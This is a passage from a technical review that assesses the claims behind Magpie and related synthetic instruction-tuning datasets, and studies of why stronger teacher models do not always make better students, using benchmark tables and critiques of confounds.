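| AlpacaEval 2, LC win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 14.62 | 15.01 | 22.66 | 95% |
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 10.58 | 15.60 | 23.99 | 63% |
| AlpacaEval 2, LC win rate against Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.85 | 41.09 | 49.27 | 57% |
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate against Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.57 | 42.07 | 50.80 | 36% |
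| Arena-Hard | 8.7 | 13.7 | 14.9 | 19% |

In the first row, the lead over WildChat falls from 8.04 points with Llama's responses to 0.39 with Qwen's, which is smaller than the standard deviation of the win rates (about one point). On Arena-Hard, the lead falls only from 6.2 points to 5.0.

Xu and colleagues call this a slight degradation. They note that the student still beats every baseline, including those with responses by GPT-4, and conclude that Magpie's success "depends little on the specific response generator". That is a fair reading of the Arena-Hard result, but it is hard to defend on the LC win rate, which is designed to be the fairer of AlpacaEval 2's two measures. Changing the generator removed almost the entire lead in LC win rate.

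For both reference models, a larger share of the lead disappears after correcting for length. One explanation is that the student trained on Qwen's responses still writes longer answers than the WildChat student, and longer answers score higher on the uncorrected measures. The lead held up best on Arena-Hard, which has no length correction in these results. Its prompts are also harder, so length may not be the only reason.

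The filter slightly biases the test because it selected pairs partly for the quality and length of Llama's responses, not Qwen's. But filtering had raised Magpie-Air's LC win rate by only 0.67 points, so losing that benefit is unlikely to explain a 7.65-point drop.

A more serious problem is that the experiment never gives the two sets of instructions the same response generator. Qwen2-7B-Instruct answered Magpie's instructions, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered WildChat's. If Qwen is the worse teacher, the equal LC scores could mean that better instructions made up for worse answers, which is roughly what Xu and colleagues argue. If Qwen is the better teacher, Magpie's instructions may be no better than WildChat's, or worse. The 95% therefore measures how much the lead depends on using Llama as the generator, and is little evidence of how good the instructions are.

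The comparison lacks a student trained on WildChat's instructions with answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. An LC win rate near 15 for that student would show that Magpie's instructions account for most of the gain, while a rate near 22 would show that Llama's answers do.

### Different instructions, same generator

Xu and colleagues compared Magpie instructions with Self-Instruct instructions, using the same model to generate the responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote all the instructions and responses, and each dataset had 100,000 pairs.

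| Training data | LC win rate | Win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Air, first 100,000 pairs | 20.17 | 21.33 | 15.7 |
| Self-Instruct with Llama 3 | 7.21 | 5.18 | 4.0 |

This is a fairer test than the main comparison, and the large gap rules out the simplest version of the teacher explanation, that any data written by Llama 3 would give high scores. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to Self-Instruct's seeds, which kept the new instructions close to a few patterns.

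The responses may differ too, even though the same model wrote them. The original Self-Instruct prompts the model with several worked examples, many with short answers, before each response. Magpie sends the instruction as an ordinary chat request, so the model answers in its usual style. Xu and colleagues followed the official Self-Instruct procedure, and if that included the worked examples, Llama would have written similarly short answers. The Self-Instruct student's plain win rate is lower than its LC win rate, which is consistent with short answers. Having Llama answer the Self-Instruct instructions again as ordinary chat requests would show how much of the gap remains.

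Feuer and Hegde (2025) ran the closest published test of the missing WildChat condition in *WILDCHAT-50M*. They kept the user messages from WildChat and had more than 50 open-weight models write new responses. They then fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 250,000 conversations from each of six generators. They evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and on IFEval and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the knowledge test MMLU), which need no judge.

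| Generator of the responses | AlpacaEval 2, LC win rate | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 41.00 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 25.14 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 24.91 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.12 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 17.26 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Command R+ | 13.44 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

With the same instructions, the LC win rate varied by 27.6 points depending on the response generator. The best and worst datasets in Xu and colleagues' full comparison of supervised fine-tuning differed by less, 17.9 points, even though instructions, generators and sizes all varied. Changing the generator hardly affected MMLU-Pro scores. Doubling the data to 500,000 conversations changed the LC win rate by less than three points for each of the four generators tested at that size.

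The table also includes a swap like the one in Magpie's ablation, replacing an 8B Llama response generator with Qwen2-7B-Instruct. This swap lowers the LC win rate by 3.9 points, compared with 7.65 in Magpie's ablation. In both experiments, the Llama student scores higher with the Llama generator, possibly because teacher and student are related.

WildChat's instructions with Llama's answers score 21.12 and Magpie-Air scores 22.66, but these scores aren't directly comparable. Feuer and Hegde used a newer student, a newer teacher and a different judge, and they trained for one pass over the data instead of two. A better comparison is between each student and its own teacher. Feuer and Hegde's teacher, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scores 30.84 in their tests, almost ten points above its student, while Magpie-Air's student is within 0.3 points of its teacher. This weakly suggests that Magpie's instructions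 may bring out more of what AlpacaEval rewards in a teacher than WildChat's do, but any of the other differences between the experiments could also explain the result.

Feuer and Hegde also built a training mixture called RE-WILD, which consists mostly of WildChat conversations with responses by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The student trained on it averaged higher across nine benchmarks than one trained on Magpie data. That result doesn't show that WildChat's instructions are better than Magpie's either, because RE-WILD also uses a different response generator and adds questions on mathematics and general knowledge.

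*Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) came closest to settling whether Magpie's instructions are better than human-written ones. Ma and colleagues took the opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million real conversations with 25 chatbots, and removed duplicates and conversations flagged as toxic, which left about 454,000 instructions. They had Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-IT write new responses, because each of these models had also generated a Magpie dataset.

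They used the new data to fine-tune the Llama 3.1 8B base model and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn tasks whose answers GPT-4 Turbo scores from 1 to 10. The table compares datasets with the same generator and number of pairs.

| Generator of the responses | Pairs | Magpie instructions | Human instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma-2-27B-IT | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

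The human instructions did better in both comparisons, by 0.59 and 0.68 points, while repeated runs of the benchmark varied by only about 0.1. The first comparison is weaker evidence because Ma and colleagues kept only the best-rated ninth of their own pairs but used the whole Magpie set. The second is fairer because the Magpie set had also been filtered, and the gap there is slightly larger.

Ma and colleagues also varied the responses while keeping the human instructions. The student scored 4.10 with the responses originally logged in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Choosing the best logged response where there were several raised this only to 4.15. The score rose to 6.40 with new responses from Gemma and to 6.82 with new responses from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.

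Replacing old responses with new ones thus gained more than two points, while replacing Magpie's instructions with human-written ones gained less than one. The sizes of these effects depend on what is being compared. The logged responses date from around mid-2023 and come from models of very uneven quality, so almost any good model from 2024 would have improved on them. But the same is true of the responses in the WildChat comparison, most of which GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote.

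These results do not support the idea that Magpie's instructions are better than real users' messages when the same model answers both. Magpie can still be more practical, because anyone with an open-weight model can run it, while collecting a million real conversations requires a popular service and its users' permission.

### Matching the official model with less data

Magpie data beats public datasets, and Xu and colleagues also claim that students trained on it match or outperform Meta's official Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used no more than 400,000 training examples, while Meta used over 10 million, and they take this as evidence of the data's quality.

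The two numbers aren't directly comparable because the official 8B model wrote every response in Magpie-Air. The student imitates a model that had already learned from Meta's 10 million examples, so its own training depends on those examples too. For Magpie-Pro, the teacher is the 70B version of the official model, which also went through Meta's alignment training. The student trained on Magpie-Pro has a higher LC win rate than the official 8B model (25.08 versus 22.92), but it learned from a much larger model.

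The result shows that a base model needs relatively few examples to learn the behaviour that scores well on AlpacaEval. Training on Magpie-Air's first 100,000 pairs already gave a length-controlled win rate of 20.17%. Other abilities transferred less well. On Arena-Hard, the Magpie-Air student scored 14.9 and its teacher 20.6, and on school mathematics the student trailed by almost 20 points.

Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with base models from Alibaba's Qwen family, fine-tuning them on Magpie-Pro and comparing them with Alibaba's own chat versions.

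| Base model | LC win rate of the official chat version | LC win rate after training on Magpie-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 3.91 | 3.48 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 5.89 | 9.10 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 14.75 | 15.10 |

Here the teacher and the official model come from different companies, so the student isn't trained on the outputs of the model it is compared with. But the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the largest student, and only the 4B model clearly outperformed the official version. These results still cannot show that 300,000 examples are enough to align a model from scratch.

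The most striking scores came after DPO on 100,000 Magpie preference pairs. The Magpie-Air student reached an LC win rate of 45.48 and the Magpie-Pro student reached 50.10, just ahead of GPT-4 Turbo. The Magpie-Air student scored about twice as high as the model that generated all its training data, so imitation alone cannot explain the result. The reward model that chose the preference pairs was in effect a second teacher, and the count of 400,000 examples leaves out the data used to train that reward model.

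### Newer judges put the official model ahead

Yin and colleagues retested the same kinds of student when they introduced PiKa, a smaller set of difficult questions that GPT-4o wrote and answered. They used GPT-4o as the main judge, with GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 as checks. GPT-4 Turbo remained the reference model on AlpacaEval 2. The first two rows below are Xu and colleagues' original results.

| Judge | Measure | Official Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Magpie-Pro student | PiKa student |
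|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LC win rate | 22.92 | 25.08 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate | 22.57 | 29.47 | – |
| GPT-4o | LC win rate | 28.36 | 24.06 | 32.82 |
| GPT-4o | Win rate | 27.93 | 28.60 | 30.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | LC win rate | 25.44 | 20.17 | 29.02 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Win rate | 25.53 | 28.54 | 27.55 |
| GPT-5 | LC win rate | 15.95 | 9.51 | 19.28 |
| GPT-5 | Win rate | 16.56 | 14.55 | 19.00 |

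The Magpie-Pro student's LC win rate was four to six and a half points below the official model's under all three newer judges. The Magpie-Air student also scored below the official model, with 25.24 under GPT-4o. In a direct comparison against the official model, the Magpie-Pro student's LC win rate was 41.28, down from 52.12 in the original tests. The claim that Magpie students match or beat the official model on AlpacaEval 2 therefore depends on the original judge.

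Answer length accounts for much of the disagreement between the plain win rate and the LC win rate. The Magpie-Pro student's answers averaged 2,461 characters, compared with 1,949 for the official model's. GPT-4.1-mini gave the Magpie-Pro student the highest plain win rate of the three models and the lowest LC win rate. GPT-5 favored the longer answers less and ranked the Magpie-Pro student last on both measures.

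Magpie's lead over older public datasets remained when GPT-4o was the judge. The WildChat student had an LC win rate of 14.75, almost the same as in the original tests, and the Magpie students were still about 10 points ahead. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 11.7 for WildChat, 20.7 for Magpie-Air, 23.9 for Magpie-Pro and 24.5 for the official model. Changing the judge cannot establish whether the lead comes from the instructions or the responses, because neither changed.

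### PiKa and its teacher

The same question applies to PiKa, which used a different teacher. Yin and colleagues' model, trained on only 30,000 pairs, beat both the official model and one trained on Magpie-Pro's 300,000 pairs. They argue that difficult instructions are a key reason. But GPT-4o, a much stronger model than Llama-3-70B-Instruct, wrote PiKa's responses. It also wrote several responses to each instruction, and a reward model chose the best one, whereas Magpie takes a single response. PiKa's responses average about 1,300 tokens, while an instruction and response together average 478 in Magpie-Pro.

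GPT-4o is also the main judge, and it may favour a student that has learned to write like GPT-4o. The PiKa student's lead over the Magpie-Pro student on the LC win rate is 8.8 points with GPT-4o as judge, 8.9 with GPT-4.1-mini and 9.8 with GPT-5, so GPT-4o doesn't favour the PiKa student more than the other two judges do. But OpenAI made all three judges, and they could share a preference for the style of an OpenAI teacher. A judge from another company would be a better check.

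Yin and colleagues ran several smaller experiments to find out why PiKa works. The PiKa datasets in the table have 10,000 pairs, but the sizes of the Magpie-Pro set and the PiKa set with Llama's responses are not stated. GPT-4o assigned the difficulty ratings.

| Instructions | Responses written by | Difficulty | LC win rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiKa | GPT-4o | 7.39 | 31.01 | 30.32 |
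| PiKa, rewritten once to be easier | Presumably GPT-4o | 3.64 | 24.36 | 17.84 |
| PiKa, rewritten twice to be easier | Presumably GPT-4o | 2.91 | 21.86 | 14.95 |
| Written by GPT-4o without personas | GPT-4o | 3.11 | 13.84 | 15.53 |
| PiKa | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 7.39 | 14.59 | 16.27 |
| Magpie-Pro | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 2.65 | 15.42 | 16.89 |

Most of these gaps are too large to be noise. Three students trained on different random samples of 10,000 PiKa pairs had LC win rates between 30.09 and 31.01, and using another reward model to select the responses gave 29.85.

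When Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the generator of Magpie-Pro, replaces GPT-4o in answering PiKa's instructions, the LC win rate falls from 31.01 to 14.59, slightly below Magpie-Pro's 15.42. This eliminates PiKa's 15.6-point lead over Magpie-Pro, so with Llama as the generator, PiKa's difficult instructions were no more useful than Magpie's easy ones.

Yin and colleagues conclude that difficult instructions need a strong generator, and their quality ratings support this. GPT-4o rated Llama's responses to the PiKa instructions 7.01 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.01 for the easier pairs in Magpie-Pro, so Llama may be unable to answer expert questions well. A student model cannot learn much from hard questions if the answers are poor. This explanation is plausible, but it means that difficulty alone does not make PiKa effective.

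The main evidence that difficulty matters comes from simplifying the PiKa instructions. A language model simplified each instruction twice, keeping its topic, and new responses were generated after each round. The LC win rate fell from 31.01 to 24.36 after the first round and to 21.86 after the second. Because the topics stayed the same, they cannot explain the drop.

Yin and colleagues say that everything except difficulty stayed fixed in this experiment, but simpler requests also lead to shorter and less detailed responses. The win rates suggest this happened. After the second rewriting, the student's plain win rate was seven points below its LC win rate, so its answers were probably much shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's. The LC win rate adjusts for the length of the student's answers, but not for the effect of training on less thorough ones. Yin and colleagues also do not say whether the reward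 model again picked the best of several responses. The experiment therefore shows that the harder pairs were better training data, but not how much of the benefit comes from the instructions themselves.

In the same experiment, PiKa's instructions were about as easy as Magpie-Pro's after two rewritings, yet the student's LC win rate was still 6.4 points higher. Difficulty cannot explain that gap, and the stronger generator is the most likely reason. But the plain win rate was two points lower than Magpie-Pro's, so on that measure the teacher's advantage disappears as the answers get shorter.

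The dataset without personas shows that a strong generator isn't enough. GPT-4o wrote all of it, but the student trained on it had an LC win rate of 13.84, the lowest in the table. Removing the personas also made the instructions easy, so this result doesn't support Yin and colleagues' conclusion that difficulty is insufficient without personas. The instructions rewritten twice are a better comparison because they were about equally easy but came from 10,000 different personas. The student trained on those scored eight points higher, probably because the instructions written without personas are nearly all alike, so even GPT-4o's answers to them do little good.

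Like Xu and colleagues, Yin and colleagues left out one condition. They did not train a student on Magpie-Pro's instructions answered by GPT-4o, which would have let them compare both sets of instructions under both generators. If that student had scored about 31, the difficulty of PiKa's instructions would have added nothing to the gain from GPT-4o's answers. A score of about 22, as with the rewritten instructions, would have supported their view that a strong teacher makes hard questions worthwhile.

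The tenfold difference in dataset size is also less impressive because most of Magpie-Pro is redundant for this purpose. When Yin and colleagues trained the student on only the 30,000 Magpie-Pro pairs that their reward model scored highest, its LC win rate was 20.86, 3.2 points lower than with 300,000 pairs. PiKa leads by 12 points at equal size, but the responses in the two sets still come from different models. On six tests without a judge, students trained on PiKa and the full Magpie-Pro set had almost identical averages, 63.5 and 63.2, while the official model averaged 67.4.

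## Why a stronger teacher does not always make a better student

In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu and colleagues compared 20 response generators and found that students often performed worse when trained on a strong model's responses than on a weaker model's. PiKa's student, however, scored more than twice as high with GPT-4o's responses as with those of the weaker Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

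### Twenty teachers, five students

The researchers selected 100,000 instructions from Magpie-Air and had 19 open-weight teacher models answer all of them. They then fine-tuned five base models, the students, on each teacher's answers. They used a twentieth teacher, GPT-4, only in a separate test. A student's score is the average of its LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and its win rate on Arena-Hard. The table shows the scores for 12 of the teachers. Minitron-4B is a cut-down version of Llama 3.1.

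| Teacher | Qwen2-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Minitron-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 4.3 | 12.9 | 10.7 | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 5.4 | 10.9 | 16.6 | 10.8 | 13.6 |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | 4.7 | 11.5 | 14.9 | 9.1 | 12.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.2 | 5.3 | 9.1 | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 2.8 | 6.6 | 11.4 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 2.4 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 5.2 | 7.7 |
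| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 3.4 | 6.1 | 11.2 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 2.3 | 4.4 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3.6 | 6.7 | 19.8 | 6.2 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5.0 | 9.0 | 16.1 | 8.2 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 4.3 | 7.8 | 15.8 | 7.6 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 5.3 | 11.7 | 18.8 | 10.4 | 15.0 |

Gemma-2-9b-it was a better teacher than Gemma-2-27b-it for four of the five students. Qwen2-7B-Instruct beat Qwen2-72B-Instruct for all five. Xu and colleagues call this the Larger Models' Paradox.

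Some of the gaps are too small to mean much. Minitron-4B's score varied between 12.4 and 13.4 when it was trained on four random samples of 80,000 instructions. Any two of those samples shared most of their instructions, so the true variation is probably larger. The 9B Gemma model's lead of 0.7 points with Qwen2-1.5B as the student could be chance, while its leads of 1.4 to 1.7 points with three other students are more convincing. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct also beat the 405B version for four students, but never by more than about 0.7 points.

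Smaller teachers did not do better in general either. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was a better teacher than Llama-3-8B-Instruct for every student, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct came first or second for all five. Size is therefore an unreliable guide for choosing between teachers, especially within a model family.

The choice of teacher affected the student's score much more than the choice among one teacher's answers. The researchers sampled five responses to each instruction from Gemma-2-9b-it and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. Minitron-4B scored 13.9 when trained on the best responses and 12.0 when trained on the worst. Across the 19 teachers, its score ranged from 1.5 to 15.0.

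### Teachers from the student's own family

Students often learned more from teachers in their own model family. Of the 19 teachers, the best for Gemma-2-2B was its own aligned version, Gemma-2-2b-it, and the best for Qwen2.5-3B was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Both teachers are small, and neither was the best for any other student. An aligned model starts from the base model's weights, so its wording is probably already fairly predictable to the base model, which then has less to change during training.

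However, belonging to the same model family as the student does not make up for being a poor teacher. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct was the second-worst teacher for its own base model and the worst for the other four students. The Llama students did not benefit from having teachers in their own family either. Llama-3.2-3B scored 10.8 with Gemma-2-9b-it and at most 5.5 with any Llama teacher, although its own aligned version was not among the 19 teachers.

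Magpie-Air's teacher, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is the aligned version of the main student, which matters for interpreting the results. Such a pairing has little practical value, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, because anyone who has the aligned version could simply use it. In *Magpie*'s generator ablation, the main student did better with Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses than with Qwen2-7B-Instruct's, but all five students in the later study did better with Qwen2-7B-Instruct on both benchmarks. The close relation between student and teacher is a likely reason for the reversal, although the two experiments also used different amounts of data and different filters.

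### Compatibility-Adjusted Reward

Training a student on every candidate teacher's responses is expensive, so Xu and colleagues looked for a way to predict which teacher would work best. Their measure, Compatibility-Adjusted Reward (CAR), combines the quality of a teacher's responses with how well they fit the base model:

CAR(D, θ) = r(D) / (1 + β · L(D, θ))

Here D is the dataset with one teacher's responses, r(D) is the average score a reward model gives those responses, and L(D, θ) is their average loss on the base model with weights θ, before fine-tuning. Responses that fit the base model poorly have a high loss, which makes the denominator larger and CAR lower. The constant β, which the researchers set to 3, controls the strength of this penalty.

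Suppose teacher A's responses have an average reward of 10 and teacher B's have 9. The table shows CAR for two base models, calculated from invented losses averaged per token.

| Teacher | Reward | Loss on first base model | CAR | Loss on second base model | CAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.6 | 10 / 2.8 = 3.57 | 0.4 | 10 / 2.2 = 4.55 |
| B | 9 | 0.4 | 9 / 2.2 = 4.09 | 0.5 | 9 / 2.5 = 3.60 |

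Teacher B has the higher CAR for the first base model and teacher A for the second, although A has the higher reward for both. The formula makes sense only if the average reward is positive. If the average reward were −10, a higher loss would bring CAR closer to zero, so a worse fit would improve a teacher's rank.

Xu and colleagues ranked the teachers by CAR and compared that ranking with the one given by the students' actual scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, averaged 0.889 over the five base models. Ranking by the reward model alone gave 0.871, so the loss term improved the prediction very little. The researchers say that CAR still outperforms the reward alone when the reward model is weaker, but their figures average 0.798 for CAR and 0.804 for the reward. Compatibility may well matter, but these correlations are weak evidence that it does.

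### Length and style

The study's most surprising result is that GPT-4 ranked last among the seven teachers tested. This test used another 100,000 instructions, from sources such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and a single student, Minitron-4B. The student averaged 5.7 with GPT-4's responses and 16.2 with those of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The other five teachers, all open-weight, gave scores between 8.6 and 14.9.

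The main objection is that judges on these benchmarks reward length and style, so a teacher may seem good because its responses have the length and style that score highly. Xu and colleagues themselves suggest that GPT-4 ranked low because its responses are shorter. Length alone does not seem to explain the ranking, since GPT-4's student still had the lowest length-controlled win rate, at 6.6%, compared with 9.5% for the next lowest and 19.2% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. But the length correction does not adjust for other features of style, such as headings and lists. The reward model's good predictions are open to the same objection, because it may reward the same style as the judges.

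Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide a partial check in *Find Your Optimal Teacher*. They trained five small base models on 50,000 of the same Magpie instructions, with responses from the same collection. They then tested the students on IFEval, TruthfulQA and LiveBench (a mixed set of tasks with known answers), none of which uses a judge to choose between the student's response and another chatbot's. The table shows averages over the five students.

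| How the researchers chose the teacher | IFEval | TruthfulQA | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest overall | 30.9 | 44.5 | 12.3 |
| Strongest in the student's family | 32.0 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| Highest CAR | 32.8 | 46.6 | 13.6 |
| Separately for each instruction | 34.1 | 48.1 | 14.4 |

Choosing a teacher by family or by CAR beat choosing the strongest teacher for every student on all three tests, so judges' tastes don't fully explain the effect. But the gains were only one or two points. In Feuer and Hegde's experiment, the choice of generator also affected judged scores far more than scores on a knowledge test. Much of the spread between teachers on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard may therefore reflect differences in style.

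The last row of the table is PerSyn, the researchers' own method. It trains a small model to predict which teacher's response to an instruction will have the best combination of reward and probability under the student. The training data is 2,500 instructions that every teacher has answered. Each remaining instruction then goes only to its predicted best teacher, so the other teachers don't have to answer it. PerSyn sent more than 95% of the instructions to the smaller teachers.

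### Reasoning traces

Mathematics is a better test because final answers are either right or wrong. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 reasoning models write long solutions to 5,000 problems and trained five base models on each teacher's solutions. They repeated the whole process three times and averaged the results. The table shows accuracy on four maths benchmarks for some of the teachers and three of the students.

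| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 29.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 34.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 18.2 |

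Across all five students, the rank correlation between a teacher's own score and its students' scores averaged only 0.23. The best teacher for Qwen2.5-3B was Qwen3-8B, which scored almost ten points below the highest-scoring teacher. DeepSeek-R1 was the second-best teacher for Llama-3.1-8B but seventh for Qwen2.5-3B.

The student's loss on the traces was a better predictor, at 0.49, but a lower loss was not always better. With Qwen2.5-7B as the student, the traces with the lowest average loss, 0.55, led to a score of 47.6, while traces with a loss of 0.65 led to 52.0 and traces with a loss of 1.36 led to 42.7. CAR penalizes every increase in loss, but some unfamiliar text seems to be useful, perhaps because a student has little to learn from text it would have written anyway.

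Yang and colleagues therefore propose the rank-surprisal ratio:

RSR = Σ min(rank, 100) / Σ surprisal

The sums run over the tokens of a trace. Surprisal is a token's loss, and rank is its position when the student's possible next tokens are ordered from most to least likely. A token with a probability of 0.1 has a surprisal of 2.3. Dividing rank by surprisal gives a ratio of 0.9 if the token is the student's second choice and 2.2 if it is the fifth. Lower ratios are better, so a trace scores well when it contains tokens that the student would rarely write but still ranks among its top candidates.

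This ratio had an average correlation of 0.86 with the students' scores, but the correlation fell to 0.70 when the researchers lowered the cap on rank from 100 to 50. More convincingly, they used the ratio to pick one of the 33 available traces for each problem, and for four of the five students, training on the selected traces worked better than training on any single teacher's traces.

### The student's own solutions

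If fit matters so much, the best training text might come from the student itself. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares four sets of solutions to maths problems. For the first, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B attempted 100,000 problems eight times each, and the researchers kept one correct solution for each of the roughly 34,000 problems it solved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 repaired flaws in these solutions to make the second set and wrote new solutions from scratch for the third. The fourth set was the original dataset's solutions. The researchers trained the same student on each set, with ordinary SFT and with a variant called dynamic fine-tuning (DFT).

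| Solutions | Average reward | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-5.2 | 1.88 | 23.3 | 30.0 |
| From the original dataset | 1.78 | 16.7 | 31.3 |
| The student's own, repaired by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 19.6 | 34.1 |
| The student's own | 1.47 | 22.7 | 37.1 |

The student's own solutions had the lowest reward but gave the best result with DFT, seven points above GPT-5.2's. With ordinary SFT, GPT-5.2's solutions were slightly ahead. DFT multiplies each token's loss by the probability the student assigns to that token, so the student learns less from unlikely tokens. This puts unfamiliar text at a disadvantage, so the seven-point lead may be due as much to the training method as to the solutions.

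The repaired solutions did worse than the unrepaired ones with both methods. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 had also made the notation denser, removing spaces and connecting words that the student normally uses. When Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct repaired the logic but kept the student's style, the repairs helped again. This teacher is from the student's own family, so the change of teacher may also have contributed.

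Limiting the problems to those the student could solve also hides a strong teacher's main advantage. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) makes a similar criticism of *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), which kept only problems that both of the teachers it compared had solved. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites that 2025 paper for the view that small students learn better from short solutions. Kajitsuka and colleagues reran the 2025 paper's experiments and found that most students, which were already aligned models, got worse at maths after training on either teacher's solutions, so the original comparison had mostly measured which teacher harmed the students less.

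They then chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning problems, on which the teachers far outperformed the students. Each teacher's training data included every problem it solved. They compared a 72B teacher with a 14B one, and a teacher that writes long solutions with one that writes short ones, looking for signs that the smallest students did better with the less capable teacher.

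Such signs appeared in 8 of the 11 tasks where training helped in the first comparison, but only 2 of 10 in the second. On the two tasks where the teachers differed most in ability, the stronger one produced students that were as good or better. Its advantage largely disappeared when both teachers had to use the same problems, so it came mainly from supplying 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct solutions. With about 100 test questions per task and mostly single runs, the result for any one task is uncertain.

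Kajitsuka and colleagues recommend the stronger teacher when the difference in ability is large and training is known to help. This advice is hard to apply to Magpie because its requests are mostly open-ended and each teacher answers all of them, so a stronger teacher does not supply more examples.

### Distillation from probabilities

The same question arises when students learn from a teacher's probabilities. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, pre-trained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens. Their main student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens with the loss

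L = (1 − α) · L_text + α · L_teacher

where L_text is the usual next-token loss and L_teacher measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

Even a 0.7B teacher trained on 30 billion tokens, which was smaller than the student and trained on less text, raised the student's accuracy on 15 benchmarks by 1.3% compared with ordinary pre-training. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the 1.7B one raised accuracy by 4.3%, the 3.8B one by 3.5% and the 8B one by 2.8%. But the two larger teachers helped the student more at predicting held-out text from the training corpus, so the best teacher depends on the test. The researchers tried six values of α for each teacher and reported the best one for each type of test, which makes every teacher look somewhat better than it is, and the smallest gains may be luck.

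The best teacher also depended on the student's size. When all the models trained on 50 billion tokens, the 0.7B and 1.7B students gained the most benchmark accuracy from the 3.8B teacher, while the 3.8B and 8B students gained the most from the 8B teacher.

*Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral AI's report on a family of small models, reports that the 14B student did better in pre-training with Mistral Small 3.1 as its teacher than with the larger and more capable Mistral Medium 3. In post-training, however, the students benefited from the Medium model. Mistral AI had made the 14B model by removing parts of Mistral Small 3.1, so the smaller teacher's advantage in pre-training may come from that relationship instead of its size. During supervised fine-tuning, a teacher that had been through preference training was always much better than one that had not, and the benefit remained after the student's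 own preference training.

The training method can also change how much a student gains from a stronger teacher. *DISTILLM-2* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains the student on responses from both models, making the teacher's responses more likely and the student's own less likely where the teacher assigns them low probability. With a 0.5B student, moving from a 7B to a 14B teacher raised the win rate from 74.9% to 76.8%. With the same group's earlier method, it stayed at 72.1%. Replacing the teacher's responses with better ones from other models lowered the student's win rate. In this method, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities throughout each response, and these may be less useful on text the teacher would not have written.

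### What a single student can establish

The ranking of teachers, and so of their datasets, can change with the student. With the same instructions and benchmarks, Gemma-2-2b-it was the best of 19 teachers for Gemma-2-2B but the tenth best for Qwen2.5-3B. Someone who tested only the first student would conclude that Gemma-2-2b-it produces the best data. Large differences are more stable, as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's consistently high rank shows, but a lead of a few points with one student may not hold for another.

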